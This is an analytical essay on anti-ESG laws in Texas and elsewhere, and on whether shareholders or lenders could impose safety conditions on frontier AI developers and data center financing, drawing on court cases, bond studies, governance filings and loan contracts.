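The American Sustainable Business Council, a business group, challenged SB 13 in court in 2024. On 3 February 2026 District Judge Alan Albright declared the law unconstitutional. He found that it restricted too much protected speech and defined "boycott" too vaguely, according to ELR's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026). The definition includes "any action" meant to penalise a fossil fuel company, which could cover public criticism.

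On 29 May the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let the state enforce SB 13 during its appeal. The one-sentence order in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026) gives no reasons, but Judge James Ho wrote in a separate opinion that the law is "about spending, not speech". He relied on a 2022 ruling by another appeals court, which upheld an Arkansas law against boycotts of Israel partly because nobody can see the message in a business decision unless the company explains it.

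That reasoning applies better to a fund that sells without publicity than to one that announces its exclusions to stigmatise a weapon. Texas can reply that the fund may criticise the weapon freely, provided that it keeps dealing with the manufacturer.

The attorney general resumed enforcement in June, according to Latham & Watkins' *Fifth Circuit Grants Stay of Injunction Blocking the Anti-ESG “Boycott Law”* (2026). In November 2026 the Climate Litigation Database's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* still listed no decision on the appeal itself. The case does not concern the firearms law. Enforcement of SB 13 could also change without a ruling. The comptroller keeps the blacklist, and Serrano's *Eckhardt, Huffines clash over Texas comptroller transition* (2026) reports that Sarah Eckhardt, a Democrat, won that office on 3 November.

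### What the laws cost and what they changed

After the two Texas laws took effect in September 2021, five of the largest underwriters of local government bonds left the state: Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Fidelity. *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) compared towns, school districts and other public borrowers that had relied heavily on these five with those that had not. It also checked that the two groups' borrowing costs had moved together beforehand, and compared the Texas borrowers with similar ones in other states.

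Borrowing costs rose by up to 41 basis points for Texas borrowers that had raised most of their money through the five banks. At the maximum increase, a city that borrowed $50 million would pay about $205,000 more a year. Fewer banks bid for each bond issue, and the winning bids were worse. Garrett and Ivanov estimate that Texas borrowers will pay $300 million to $500 million in extra interest on the $31.8 billion they borrowed in the first eight months.

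This is good evidence of a short-term cost, but the study does not show how long it lasted, and other banks may have entered the market later. InvestmentNews' *Texas anti-ESG laws costing state more than $700M, study says* (2024) reports that a 2024 study supported by business groups estimated the wider loss to the Texas economy at more than $700 million and 3,000 jobs. These totals are less certain than the bond figures because they depend on how lost money affects the rest of the economy.

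Garrett and Ivanov's result also bears on whether exclusion can hurt a weapons maker. When five large banks stopped serving these borrowers, the borrowers could not fully replace them, even in a large, competitive market. The increase of 41 basis points is about 90 times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure of 0.44 basis points for shunned shares. The comparison is rough because one figure concerns bonds and the other shares, but it supports the view that banks are harder to replace than shareholders.

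Evidence on whether the laws changed investors' policies is mixed. The five banks at first gave up business in Texas instead of meeting its conditions, although Citigroup later tried to return. Texas removed BlackRock from its blacklist in June 2025 after the company left two major climate groups, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Florida, more than 100 banks had agreed to comply with the state's rules by January 2024, but that figure does not show how many had to change anything.

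Studies of anti-ESG laws have found small effects on investment funds and companies. Rajgopal, Srivastava and Zhao (2026), in *Economic Substance Behind Texas Political Anti-ESG Sanctions*, found that the funds Texas banned were largely index funds under an ESG brand, so banning them changed little. Their earlier summary, *Do Political Anti-ESG Sanctions Have Any Economic Substance?* (2023), reported no evidence that the ban materially affected the funds. Sun, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-ESG Policy Spillovers*, found that companies' ESG performance fell by 2.5 to 3 percent of a standard deviation when pension funds that held their shares came under such laws.

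These studies concern ESG in general, and mostly fossil fuels. None tests whether a bank or fund dropped a rule against cluster munitions or nuclear weapons.

### Federal action in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has moved in the same direction as these states. In February 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot, according to Financier Worldwide's *US legal developments targeting ESG*. The administration also backed a lawsuit in which 11 states accuse large asset managers of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. If that suit succeeds, investors who coordinate against an industry will face more legal risk, which matters because exclusion has little effect without coordination.

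In April 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to act against state laws that promote ESG. In May, the Labor Department said it would replace a Biden-era rule under which some ESG strategies could satisfy ERISA. An order in December discouraged large proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how shareholders should vote, from promoting ESG. The House has since passed a bill to curb ESG investing by private pension plans. The bill would also need the Senate's approval.

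The executive order most relevant to weapons makers, issued on 7 August 2025, accused banks of restricting law-abiding people's and businesses' access to financial services, Columbia Law School reports. Law-abiding businesses include missile makers as well as gun shops. But an executive order instructs government agencies, so its effect on a bank's weapons policy depends on how regulators apply it.

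### Whose policy should the money follow?

The best argument for these laws is that voters elect a legislature to decide which industries are acceptable, so a pension board that excludes a lawful one is making policy that nobody voted for. The conflict is plain when a government buys weapons while a public fund refuses to invest in the companies that make them. Ho adds that citizens expect public bodies to care how officials use public money.

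This argument is weaker against excluding cluster munitions in a country that has banned them, because the fund is then following the legislature's policy. It also does not fully justify Texas's SB 13. A state may decide how to invest its own money, but SB 13 also penalises a firm for how it invests other clients' money.

Members' views also matter, since a pension is part of their pay. Someone who thinks cluster bombs are wrong may not want to retire on the profits, and usually cannot move the money elsewhere without losing the employer's contributions. Another member may think the same weapon is necessary. The English test handles this disagreement reasonably well, because it allows an ethical exclusion only if members share the concern and the financial cost is small. ERISA avoids the disagreement by allowing only financial considerations.

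Pension funds can also cite fiduciary duty as a reason not to comply with laws that restrict exclusion. Kentucky's county pension system decided that it did not have to comply with the state's blacklist law because the law was inconsistent with the system's duty to its members. Most such laws have exceptions for cases where selling would cause a loss.

A law that bans investing in producers, as Italy's does, removes most of the conflict for trustees. Their duty to members never requires them to break the law, so they do not have to ask whether members agree or prove that the exclusion costs little. They still have to decide which companies count as producers.

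A treaty without a national law on investment gives trustees weaker grounds for exclusion, because it binds only the state. The United Kingdom has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions but has no law specifically against investing in producers. A British trustee can cite the treaty as a reason to think that members object, but must still consider the financial cost. The trustee cannot make the same argument about nuclear weapons, because the United Kingdom has not joined the treaty banning them. The United States has joined neither treaty, and an American trustee would need a financial reason under ERISA anyway.

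## Could shareholders constrain frontier AI developers?

Large investors could influence a frontier AI developer by refusing to buy its new shares until it met certain safety conditions. They would not have to wait for any government to act, whereas treaties take years to negotiate and bind only the states that join them. A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and several need outside money on a scale that few weapons makers do. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

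The proposal is strongest for new shares, because the company receives the money investors pay for them. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold about 956 million and existing shareholders sold the rest, so Anthropic received about $79 billion of the $81.3 billion before fees.

### Who controls the developers

Most of the leading developers now belong to listed companies, but at each of the five below, outside shareholders cannot outvote the people in control.

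| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Seven founders have 50.1 percent of most votes, and a trust elects most directors |
| OpenAI | Private | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the board |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which is listed | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about 53 percent of votes |
| Meta | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of votes |
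| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which is listed | Elon Musk had 85 percent of votes before the listing |

**Anthropic** has the most unusual arrangement. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before listing, the founders jointly hold a single share that always carries 50.1 percent of the general vote. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic warns in the filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

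The founders' share of the vote follows the split among public shareholders if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, and it disappears once fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days. The trust's power does not expire, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust is meant to keep the company from putting profit ahead of its mission, but under this arrangement an investor who wants more caution also has to persuade the trustees or founders.

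After **OpenAI**, the maker of ChatGPT, restructured in October 2025, its foundation owned 26 percent of the company and Microsoft 27 percent, according to The Statesman's *Explained*. Later share sales have probably reduced both stakes. Chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, arguing that concerns about AI safety made it the wrong time, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

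Alphabet and Meta give their founders shares with ten votes each. At Alphabet, these make up 6.9 percent of all shares but carry 58.9 percent of the votes, and 45 percent of shares carry no votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The figure for Zuckerberg comes from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), an analysis by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on voting.

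The rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and raised $75 billion when it went public in June. investingLive (2026) reports that Musk holds 93.6 percent of its shares that carry ten votes each.

### What investors have tried

Shareholders have mostly asked AI companies for reports. In December 2023, 21 percent of votes at Microsoft supported a report on AI-generated misinformation, and two months later 37.5 percent at Apple supported one on its use of AI, according to Sustainable Investor. Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026.

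Part of the fall may come from a change in the mix of proposals. AI proposals at the three companies reached double digits for the first time in 2026, and some attracted almost no support. But the decline also fits a wider trend. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the number of environmental and social proposals on American ballots fell by 58 percent in two years, and that none won a majority in the first half of 2026.

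Companies can also now keep proposals off the ballot more easily. In 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed Amazon's requests to exclude 12 proposals and agreed with only five. In 2026, without that review, Amazon sought to exclude seven, and none of them went to a vote.

The best-organised attempt concerned how governments use Google's AI and cloud services. More than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, backed a proposal for Alphabet to report on gaps in its oversight of customers' data. They cited Project Nimbus, Alphabet's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. The coalition managed $1.15 trillion but held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05 percent of a company worth $4.4 trillion. Norway's oil fund announced that it would support the proposal (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*).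 The proposal received 6 percent of the vote.

The founders' votes explain only part of this defeat. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how the results would have looked without the ten-vote shares, assuming that their owners all sided with the board:

| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Actual support | Estimate without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2 percent | 37.6 percent |
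| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3 percent | 28.6 percent |
| Report on data privacy, backed by the oil fund | 6.0 percent | 18.5 percent |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7 percent | 11.5 percent |
| Report on AI's water use | 1.5 percent | 4.6 percent |
| Give every share one vote | 31.1 percent | 95.9 percent |

Alphabet's outside shareholders overwhelmingly want every share to have one vote, but on these estimates most of them also opposed all five AI proposals. The proposals would therefore still have failed under equal voting. None of them asked Alphabet to delay a model or limit its abilities, and such a request would probably have received even less support.

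Shareholder proposals can influence a company before the vote. SHARE, a Canadian group that works with institutional investors, wanted Alphabet to make a board committee responsible for AI. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to reject the proposal. Other pressures could explain the new committee, though, and it met only once that year.

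No large fund appears to have publicly excluded a company for developing frontier AI, and AI developers don't seem to face a divestment campaign comparable to PAX's work on cluster munitions. The dispute that led Norway to suspend its ethical rules involved Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, but it was about how customers used their cloud services, not the development of more capable models.

### Investors in the 2023 crisis at OpenAI

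OpenAI's history shows that investors can have influence without votes. On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and the other investors had no say either.

Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also had a financial interest, because they were due to sell shares in a deal valuing the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

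The staff's threat to leave probably mattered most, since OpenAI would have been worth little without them. But Microsoft made the threat credible by offering them jobs. Investors therefore helped reverse a decision they had no legal power to block. They used this influence to restore a chief executive who was good for the value of their shares, not to demand more caution. The episode suggests that investors are more likely to act together when their money is at risk. It does not show that they would always oppose a safety measure, since the board did not say it had acted over safety.

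### How AI differs from banned weapons

| | Cluster munitions | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed ban | A treaty with 112 parties | None |
| Definition | A legal definition with limits on weight and number | No agreed definition |
| Share of company revenue | Usually small | Nearly all at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Weight in stock indices | Small | About 5 percent for Alphabet alone |
| Substitutes for lost capital | Profits, customers' advances | Profits, business partners, other investors |
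| State backing | Governments that buy the weapon | The US government and others as customers |

Investors have a weaker case for excluding AI developers because AI is not banned. A bank that refuses to finance cluster munitions can cite a treaty and, in some countries, a national law, but an investor that refuses to finance AI can cite only its own judgement. Many of the investor's clients probably use AI themselves. British pension trustees would find it hard to show that their members object. American trustees of private pension plans would need a financial reason, such as the risk of lawsuits or an accident.

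Investors would also have to define a frontier AI developer. They could use the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But a fixed threshold covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper, and it doesn't measure how carefully a company tests its models. Investors could instead exclude companies that refuse outside safety evaluations. That criterion would be closer to what investors care about but harder to check.

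The most important difference may be how much of a company's revenue depends on the product. Textron could give up its cluster bomb and keep selling aircraft, but Anthropic and OpenAI would lose most of their business if they gave up frontier AI. Their managers would therefore resist a demand to stop much more strongly than Textron's did. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, but they use AI throughout their products and could not easily sell it off as a separate division.

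Shareholders could more realistically demand safer development. Edmans and colleagues suggest that permanent exclusion suits companies that can do little to make their products less harmful. AI companies can do more to reduce the risk, for example by testing models for longer before release or giving outside evaluators more access. By that reasoning, promising to invest in AI companies that meet a safety standard is a better approach than refusing to invest in any of them.

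Several developers no longer depend on new investors. Alphabet made a profit of $132 billion in 2025 and returned $46 billion to shareholders by buying back its own shares. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. With the money from its listing, it would have over $200 billion. But *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. It will have to pay for these from revenue or raise more money.

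Technology companies also finance and supply one another. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, although Google competes with it. Anthropic pays SpaceX, which owns another competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). These companies have commercial reasons to keep investing even if pension funds refuse.

OpenAI is the most exposed of the five. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed too little interest, so it cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). Citing the *Financial Times*, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion by early December.

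These investors objected to the price and to OpenAI's need for cash, not to its products. But the round shows how a shortage of willing investors affects a developer. The lower valuation hardly matters, because OpenAI has to sell 1.6 percent of itself instead of 1.4 percent to raise $20 billion. The missing $10 billion matters much more. Danthine and Hugard expect exclusion to affect new financing most, and that seems to apply here, at least until OpenAI goes public.

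### A larger target

AI companies are a much larger part of the stock market than weapons makers. Alphabet alone is worth $4.4 trillion, about 5 percent of the $88.58 trillion in MSCI's World index excluding controversial weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that AI developers make up 10 percent of the market and their shares have a correlation of 0.8 with other shares. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula then gives 6% × 10% × (1 − 0.8²), or 21.6 basis points, multiplied by the ratio of the excluders' money to everyone else's.

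| Share of capital that excludes | Weapons makers (0.5 percent of the market) | AI developers (10 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.08 basis points | 1.1 basis points |
| 20 percent | 0.38 basis points | 5.4 basis points |
| 60 percent | 2.3 basis points | 32 basis points |

The effect of divestment on AI developers is about 14 times as large as on weapons makers, but still modest. If investors with a fifth of all capital had refused to buy Anthropic's shares, the $79 billion it raised would have cost it about $43 million more a year. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than six hours, based on its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

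Investors would take a much larger risk by excluding AI developers than by excluding weapons makers. If the excluded shares return 10 percentage points more than the rest of the market in a year, a fund without weapons makers trails the index by 0.05 points, and a fund without AI developers trails it by 1 point. For a $1 billion fund, that is $500,000 and $10 million. If the excluded shares return 10 points less than the rest of the market, the funds beat the index by the same amounts.

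On these assumptions, excluding AI developers has 14 times the effect of excluding weapons makers but exposes an investor to 20 times the loss. The effect grows less than the risk because AI shares move more closely with the market. Also excluding chipmakers and cloud companies would increase both numbers. Few pension funds could accept that much risk for such a small effect, although the effect would be larger if the others took part.

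### The case for owning the shares

An investor worried about AI could also hold shares in the companies. The usual reason is to vote, as Broccardo and colleagues recommend, but outside shareholders' votes cannot decide the outcome at these five companies.

A more promising version of the argument concerns competition between developers. A company that slows down alone may lose business to its rivals. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow its development unless the whole industry does. A pension fund that owns shares in all the listed developers loses less than a founder would if one company falls behind another, so it has more reason than any founder to want them all to be careful. It could, for example, ask each of them to agree to the same outside evaluations.

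But the fund still could not outvote the founders, and developers that are private or in China might not take part. Coordinating the companies could also be illegal. An agreement to slow AI development might lead to a lawsuit like the one 11 American states have brought against asset managers over coal.

Another reason to own AI shares is to hedge. Suppose a foundation spends its money on making AI safer. If AI advances quickly, the risks will probably be more urgent and the foundation will need more money. AI companies' shares will probably also have risen, so owning them would provide that money. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls this strategy mission hedging.

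For example, a foundation with $100 million could put $20 million into AI shares and the rest into investments that return 5 percent either way:

| | Fast progress: AI shares triple | Slow progress: AI shares halve |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI shares | $144 million | $94 million |
| Without them | $105 million | $105 million |

The foundation gains $39 million if progress is fast and loses $11 million if it is slow. If the two are equally likely, this is a good bet, even ignoring that money for safety work is more valuable when progress is fast. A foundation would have to choose its own figures, and less optimistic ones could easily give a worse result.

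If the foundation hedges by buying shares on the stock exchange, it does very little to finance the problem, for the same reason that selling shares barely hurts the company. Someone who believes that divestment significantly raises a developer's cost of capital should also believe that hedging significantly lowers it. Buying new shares in a private funding round is harder to defend, because the company might not find another investor.

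The hedge can also fail when the foundation needs it. A serious accident or strict new laws could make AI shares fall just as safety work became more urgent. Fast progress might benefit AI's customers rather than its developers, or leave too little time to spend the money. A foundation whose wealth depends on AI companies may also become reluctant to criticise them, and it cannot stigmatise them by refusing to invest. These problems matter more for a group that campaigns in public than for one that only funds research.

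### Autonomous weapons as a first criterion

If funds begin to exclude companies over AI, they will probably start with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Many funds already have rules on controversial weapons, and adding a category is easier than writing a policy on AI in general. Norway's 2020 commission proposed adding autonomous weapons to the oil fund's rules. However, no treaty bans these weapons, and the EU's and MSCI's lists of controversial weapons don't include them.

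AI developers have also become more involved with the armed forces. In 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Google and OpenAI have since signed agreements with the Pentagon, which raised concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Nolan. Some staff at Google DeepMind in London started a campaign to unionize in response. An investor in the coalition at Alphabet worried that the company would find it harder to recruit talented people, which could hurt it more than a slightly lower share price would.

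A rule on autonomous weapons would need to define the product and decide which suppliers count. The Norwegian Council on Ethics' definition of a key component, a part both tailored to the weapon and essential to it, gives an idea of how this might work. Suppose a drone maker builds an attack drone that chooses its own targets, and three companies supply it:

- **A software company** writes the program that identifies targets. It meets both parts of the definition, so the fund excludes it along with the drone maker.
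- **An AI developer** retrains its general-purpose model to plan the drone's attacks. It probably meets the definition too, if the drone cannot attack without the model.
- **A second AI developer** sells the drone maker the same model that it sells to everyone, and engineers use it to write code. It fails the first part of the definition, so the fund keeps its shares.

A software update could let a drone that needs human approval to attack do so without it, so the fund might not be able to tell which kind a company makes. Developers may not know either. The Alphabet investors wanted to find out whether Google can see how governments use its AI after buying it.

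A revenue threshold would make the rule almost useless against large companies. Even if Alphabet had received the whole $1.2 billion for Project Nimbus in 2025, that would have been 0.3 percent of its revenue. With a threshold of 5 percent, the company could have earned $20 billion from autonomous weapons that year without being excluded. Without a threshold, one military contract could force a fund to sell about 5 percent of its portfolio, an outcome Norway's government wanted to avoid.

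Such a rule is most likely to affect young arms makers that specialise in autonomous weapons and still need outside money. A large AI developer could comply at little cost by turning down some military work, and it could still train more capable models.

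## Could lenders constrain AI data center construction?

AI developers train and run their models in data centers, large buildings full of specialised chips. Companies are borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars to build them, which may let lenders influence AI. A lender can set conditions before it lends, without having to win a shareholder vote. Lenders have constrained an industry before, when banks adopted coal policies that reduced coal companies' borrowing.

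### How companies pay for data centers

The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, pay for much of their construction out of profits. They also sell corporate bonds, which they must repay whether or not the data centers earn anything. Smaller companies rely more on bank loans and on private credit, which is lending by investment funds.

Both kinds of company also use special-purpose companies. Such a company owns only a building or a set of chips, borrows against it and repays the lenders from the rent on a long lease. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes the usual sequence, in which a bank or private credit fund lends money for construction and the owner sells bonds to repay the loan once the building is finished and has a tenant.

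The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with strong credit ratings. Hyperscalers' capital spending for the year is around $700 billion, according to 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese report based on The Information's journalism. Bonds could therefore cover at most 44 percent of that spending, and most of the rest probably comes from profits.

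Counting leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans as well as bonds, these companies' potential exposure is slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. If lenders suddenly refused to finance data centers, savers and companies with no say over AI could lose money too.

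### Meta's Hyperion campus, from loan to repayment

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is one of the largest of these projects, and its financing is unusually well documented:

1. In October 2025 Meta and funds run by Blue Owl, an investment firm, formed a joint venture to own the campus. Blue Owl's funds hold 80 percent and Meta 20 percent. The funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta, which contributed land and unfinished buildings, received about $3 billion, according to Meta (2025).
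2. Beignet Investor, a special-purpose company, raised $27.3 billion by selling bonds. Funds run by the bond manager PIMCO were the majority investors, according to Clifford Chance (2025), which advised them. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, Fortune (2025) reports.
3. The venture is spending about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections. This budget does not include the chips.
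4. Meta will rent the campus from 2029. Each lease lasts four years at first, and Meta can extend it to as many as 20. The rent repays the bondholders.

The rent for the first four years is $12.31 billion, according to Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026. That is less than half of the debt, so the bondholders need Meta to renew the leases or compensate them. Meta has therefore guaranteed the value of the campus for its first 16 years of operation. The guarantee starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If the company left when the guaranteed value was $25 billion and the campus was worth $10 billion, Meta could owe the venture $15 billion.

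Meta also bears much of the construction risk. *Study*, a blog post by the investor findvalue23, says Meta must pay rent even if the buildings are late, though it gets credits that the venture refunds later. The post also says Meta covers costs above 105 percent of the budget. Bondholders would lose money mainly if Meta could not pay. Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* reports that S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta.

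Meta nevertheless keeps the debt off its balance sheet. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this treatment but flagged it as a critical audit matter. Such deals are common. IFR also reports Moody's estimate that five large technology companies doubled their lease commitments in a year to $969 billion, and that more than two thirds of this is not yet on their balance sheets.

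These guarantees give the bondholders little financial reason to care about AI safety. If a government ordered Meta to switch off a dangerous model, Meta would probably still owe the rent.

### What an extra percentage point would cost

The Hyperion bonds yielded 6.58 percent when Beignet issued them, so the interest on $27.3 billion is about $1.8 billion a year. If lenders had demanded one percentage point more, the interest would have risen by $273 million a year, or 15 percent. But Meta (2026) reports revenue of $201 billion for 2025, so the company takes in $273 million in about half a day.

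Investors have already raised the price of borrowing by part of that amount. In July 2026 they wanted more than 7 percent to finance a nearly identical Meta campus in El Paso, Texas, according to Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026). On $12 billion of bonds, that is at least $50 million a year more than at Hyperion's rate. Some of the difference may reflect the general rise in interest rates rather than concern about AI. Meta did not cancel the campus before the sale despite the higher price.

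An extra percentage point of interest matters more to a developer with thin margins. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at 11 percent for a project that earns 12 percent. It makes $10 million a year, and one more point would wipe that out. Financing costs for some data centers are reportedly already close to this level.

### Where a safety condition could go

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) shows several ways a loan contract controls a borrower. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI computing power. In May 2026 its subsidiary arranged to borrow up to $3.1 billion from a group of lenders to buy chips and other equipment.

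The subsidiary receives the money in stages and must meet conditions before each withdrawal. It must have insurance and enough cash, for example, and the loan cannot exceed a set value for the chips. It also makes covenants, promises that last until it has repaid the loan, such as keeping its property in good repair. A borrower that breaks a covenant can be in default, and lenders can then typically refuse further money, demand immediate repayment and seize the chips.

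None of CoreWeave's conditions for withdrawing money concerns the safety of the models that customers run on the chips. Many loan contracts are private, so other lenders may have asked for safety terms without the public knowing.

Lenders do set some conditions unrelated to repayment. CoreWeave's subsidiary may not use its loan to do business with people under sanctions, and the contract specifically mentions violations by a lender. Banks insist on this condition because they could otherwise break the law themselves. Dutch and Italian banks also check borrowers for links to cluster munitions because national law requires it. A safety condition would therefore be much more likely if a law made lenders partly responsible for what they finance.

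A lender that wanted to impose a safety condition voluntarily could do so at several stages:

| Stage | Possible condition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the lease | The AI developer accepts outside safety tests for as long as it rents | The developer can rent elsewhere |
| Each withdrawal | An outside evaluator has recently tested the developer's models | Withholding money leaves a half-built site |
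| After the last withdrawal | The developer keeps reporting test results | Lenders have only default as a threat |
| Refinancing | New safety terms in return for a new loan | The data center is already running |

The withdrawals are probably the best opportunity, because the borrower still needs money. Suppose lenders promise $3 billion in six equal installments, and the developer refuses a safety test after the third. The lenders can withhold the remaining $1.5 billion, but an unfinished data center earns no rent to repay the $1.5 billion they have already lent, so they would be tempted to waive the test. CoreWeave's contract allows such a waiver if enough lenders agree.

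Once a data center is built, a default on its loan is a poor way to stop an AI developer that rents it. Lenders that take over a building normally want the lease to survive so that they keep receiving rent. Clifford Chance recommends terms that let the tenant stay after a foreclosure as long as it pays. The developer could therefore keep training models in the data center after the lenders took ownership.

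Clifford Chance also warns that bonds get worse ratings when a tenant can leave early or reduce its rent. A safety rule that let either side end the lease would therefore make the project more expensive to finance. Lenders could avoid this problem by instead charging a higher interest rate if the company missed a safety test. An extra quarter of a percentage point on Hyperion's debt would cost $68 million a year, which might persuade a company to accept a cheap test but not to delay an important model.

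Verification is another problem. Lenders already hire engineers to check construction, but these engineers may know nothing about the models. An outside evaluator would need access to the developer's systems and a clear standard for passing or failing.

### Most borrowers are not the AI developer

A loan contract binds the borrower, which is often a different company from the one that trains the models.

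| Deal | Borrower | Company renting the site, chips or computing | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Beignet Investor | Meta | Meta |
| Oracle's Michigan campus | RD Michigan Property Owner I | Oracle | Oracle's customers |
| CoreWeave's July 2025 loan | CoreWeave | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's 2026 chip deal | A leasing company | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The Michigan borrower issued $14 billion of notes, and Oracle guarantees the rent, according to the rating agency KBRA (2026). CoreWeave's earlier $2.6 billion loan was to provide computing to OpenAI, according to CoreWeave (2025).

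A safety condition can reach the developer only through the lease or customer contract. In Michigan, it would also have to be in Oracle's contracts with its own customers. According to Clifford Chance, the terms that determine a bond's rating are mostly fixed when the tenant signs the lease. Investors offered the bonds after construction are therefore too late to add obligations to the lease, although they can still refuse to buy.

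Many borrowers already promise to obey the law, but the same problem limits that promise. CoreWeave's subsidiary must obey laws "now in effect or hereafter enacted" where a violation could seriously harm its business or the loan. Lenders could therefore help enforce a future law that regulated the companies that own AI chips, but a law that regulated only AI developers would not apply to the subsidiary.

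### The standards banks already use

Many banks follow the Equator Principles, a voluntary framework for managing the environmental and social risks of large projects. They apply to project finance above $10 million, according to Standard Chartered's *Equator Principles Reporting 2025*, and to some related loans and advice. Ordinary corporate bonds are not among the five products they cover, so the principles do not apply to much of the hyperscalers' borrowing.

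In May 2026 the organisation behind the Equator Principles published guidance on data centers, written by the engineering firm Arup (Equator Principles, 2026). The guidance covers energy, emissions, water, waste, governance and effects on nearby communities. None of its chapter headings refers to AI models or their use, but it includes independent review, which banks could adapt to AI safety. Arup also served as an independent engineer on Hyperion.

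Banks have already tied data center loans to environmental targets. Thirty institutions lent AirTrunk $2.325 billion for a campus in Malaysia under terms that include environmental performance indicators, according to OneStop ESG's *AirTrunk Secures $2.325 Billion Green Financing for Malaysia Data Centre*. One common indicator is a data center's total power use divided by the power its computers use, which anyone with access to the meters can check. AI safety has no comparably simple measurement. *Sustainable debt finds a niche in data centers* (Venkataraman, 2026) describes even environmental lending to data centers as nascent, though growing.

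### Why lenders pulled back in 2026

Lenders became noticeably more cautious during 2026. Most of the reported cases are about price:

| Borrower | What happened |
|---|---|
| SpaceX, June | Paid about 0.4 points more than similarly rated companies on its ten-year bonds |
| Amazon, July | Offered 0.18 to 0.21 points of extra yield in a $25 billion bond sale |
| CleanSpark | Sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar |
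| Nebius, October | Dropped a planned bond issue, but borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup |

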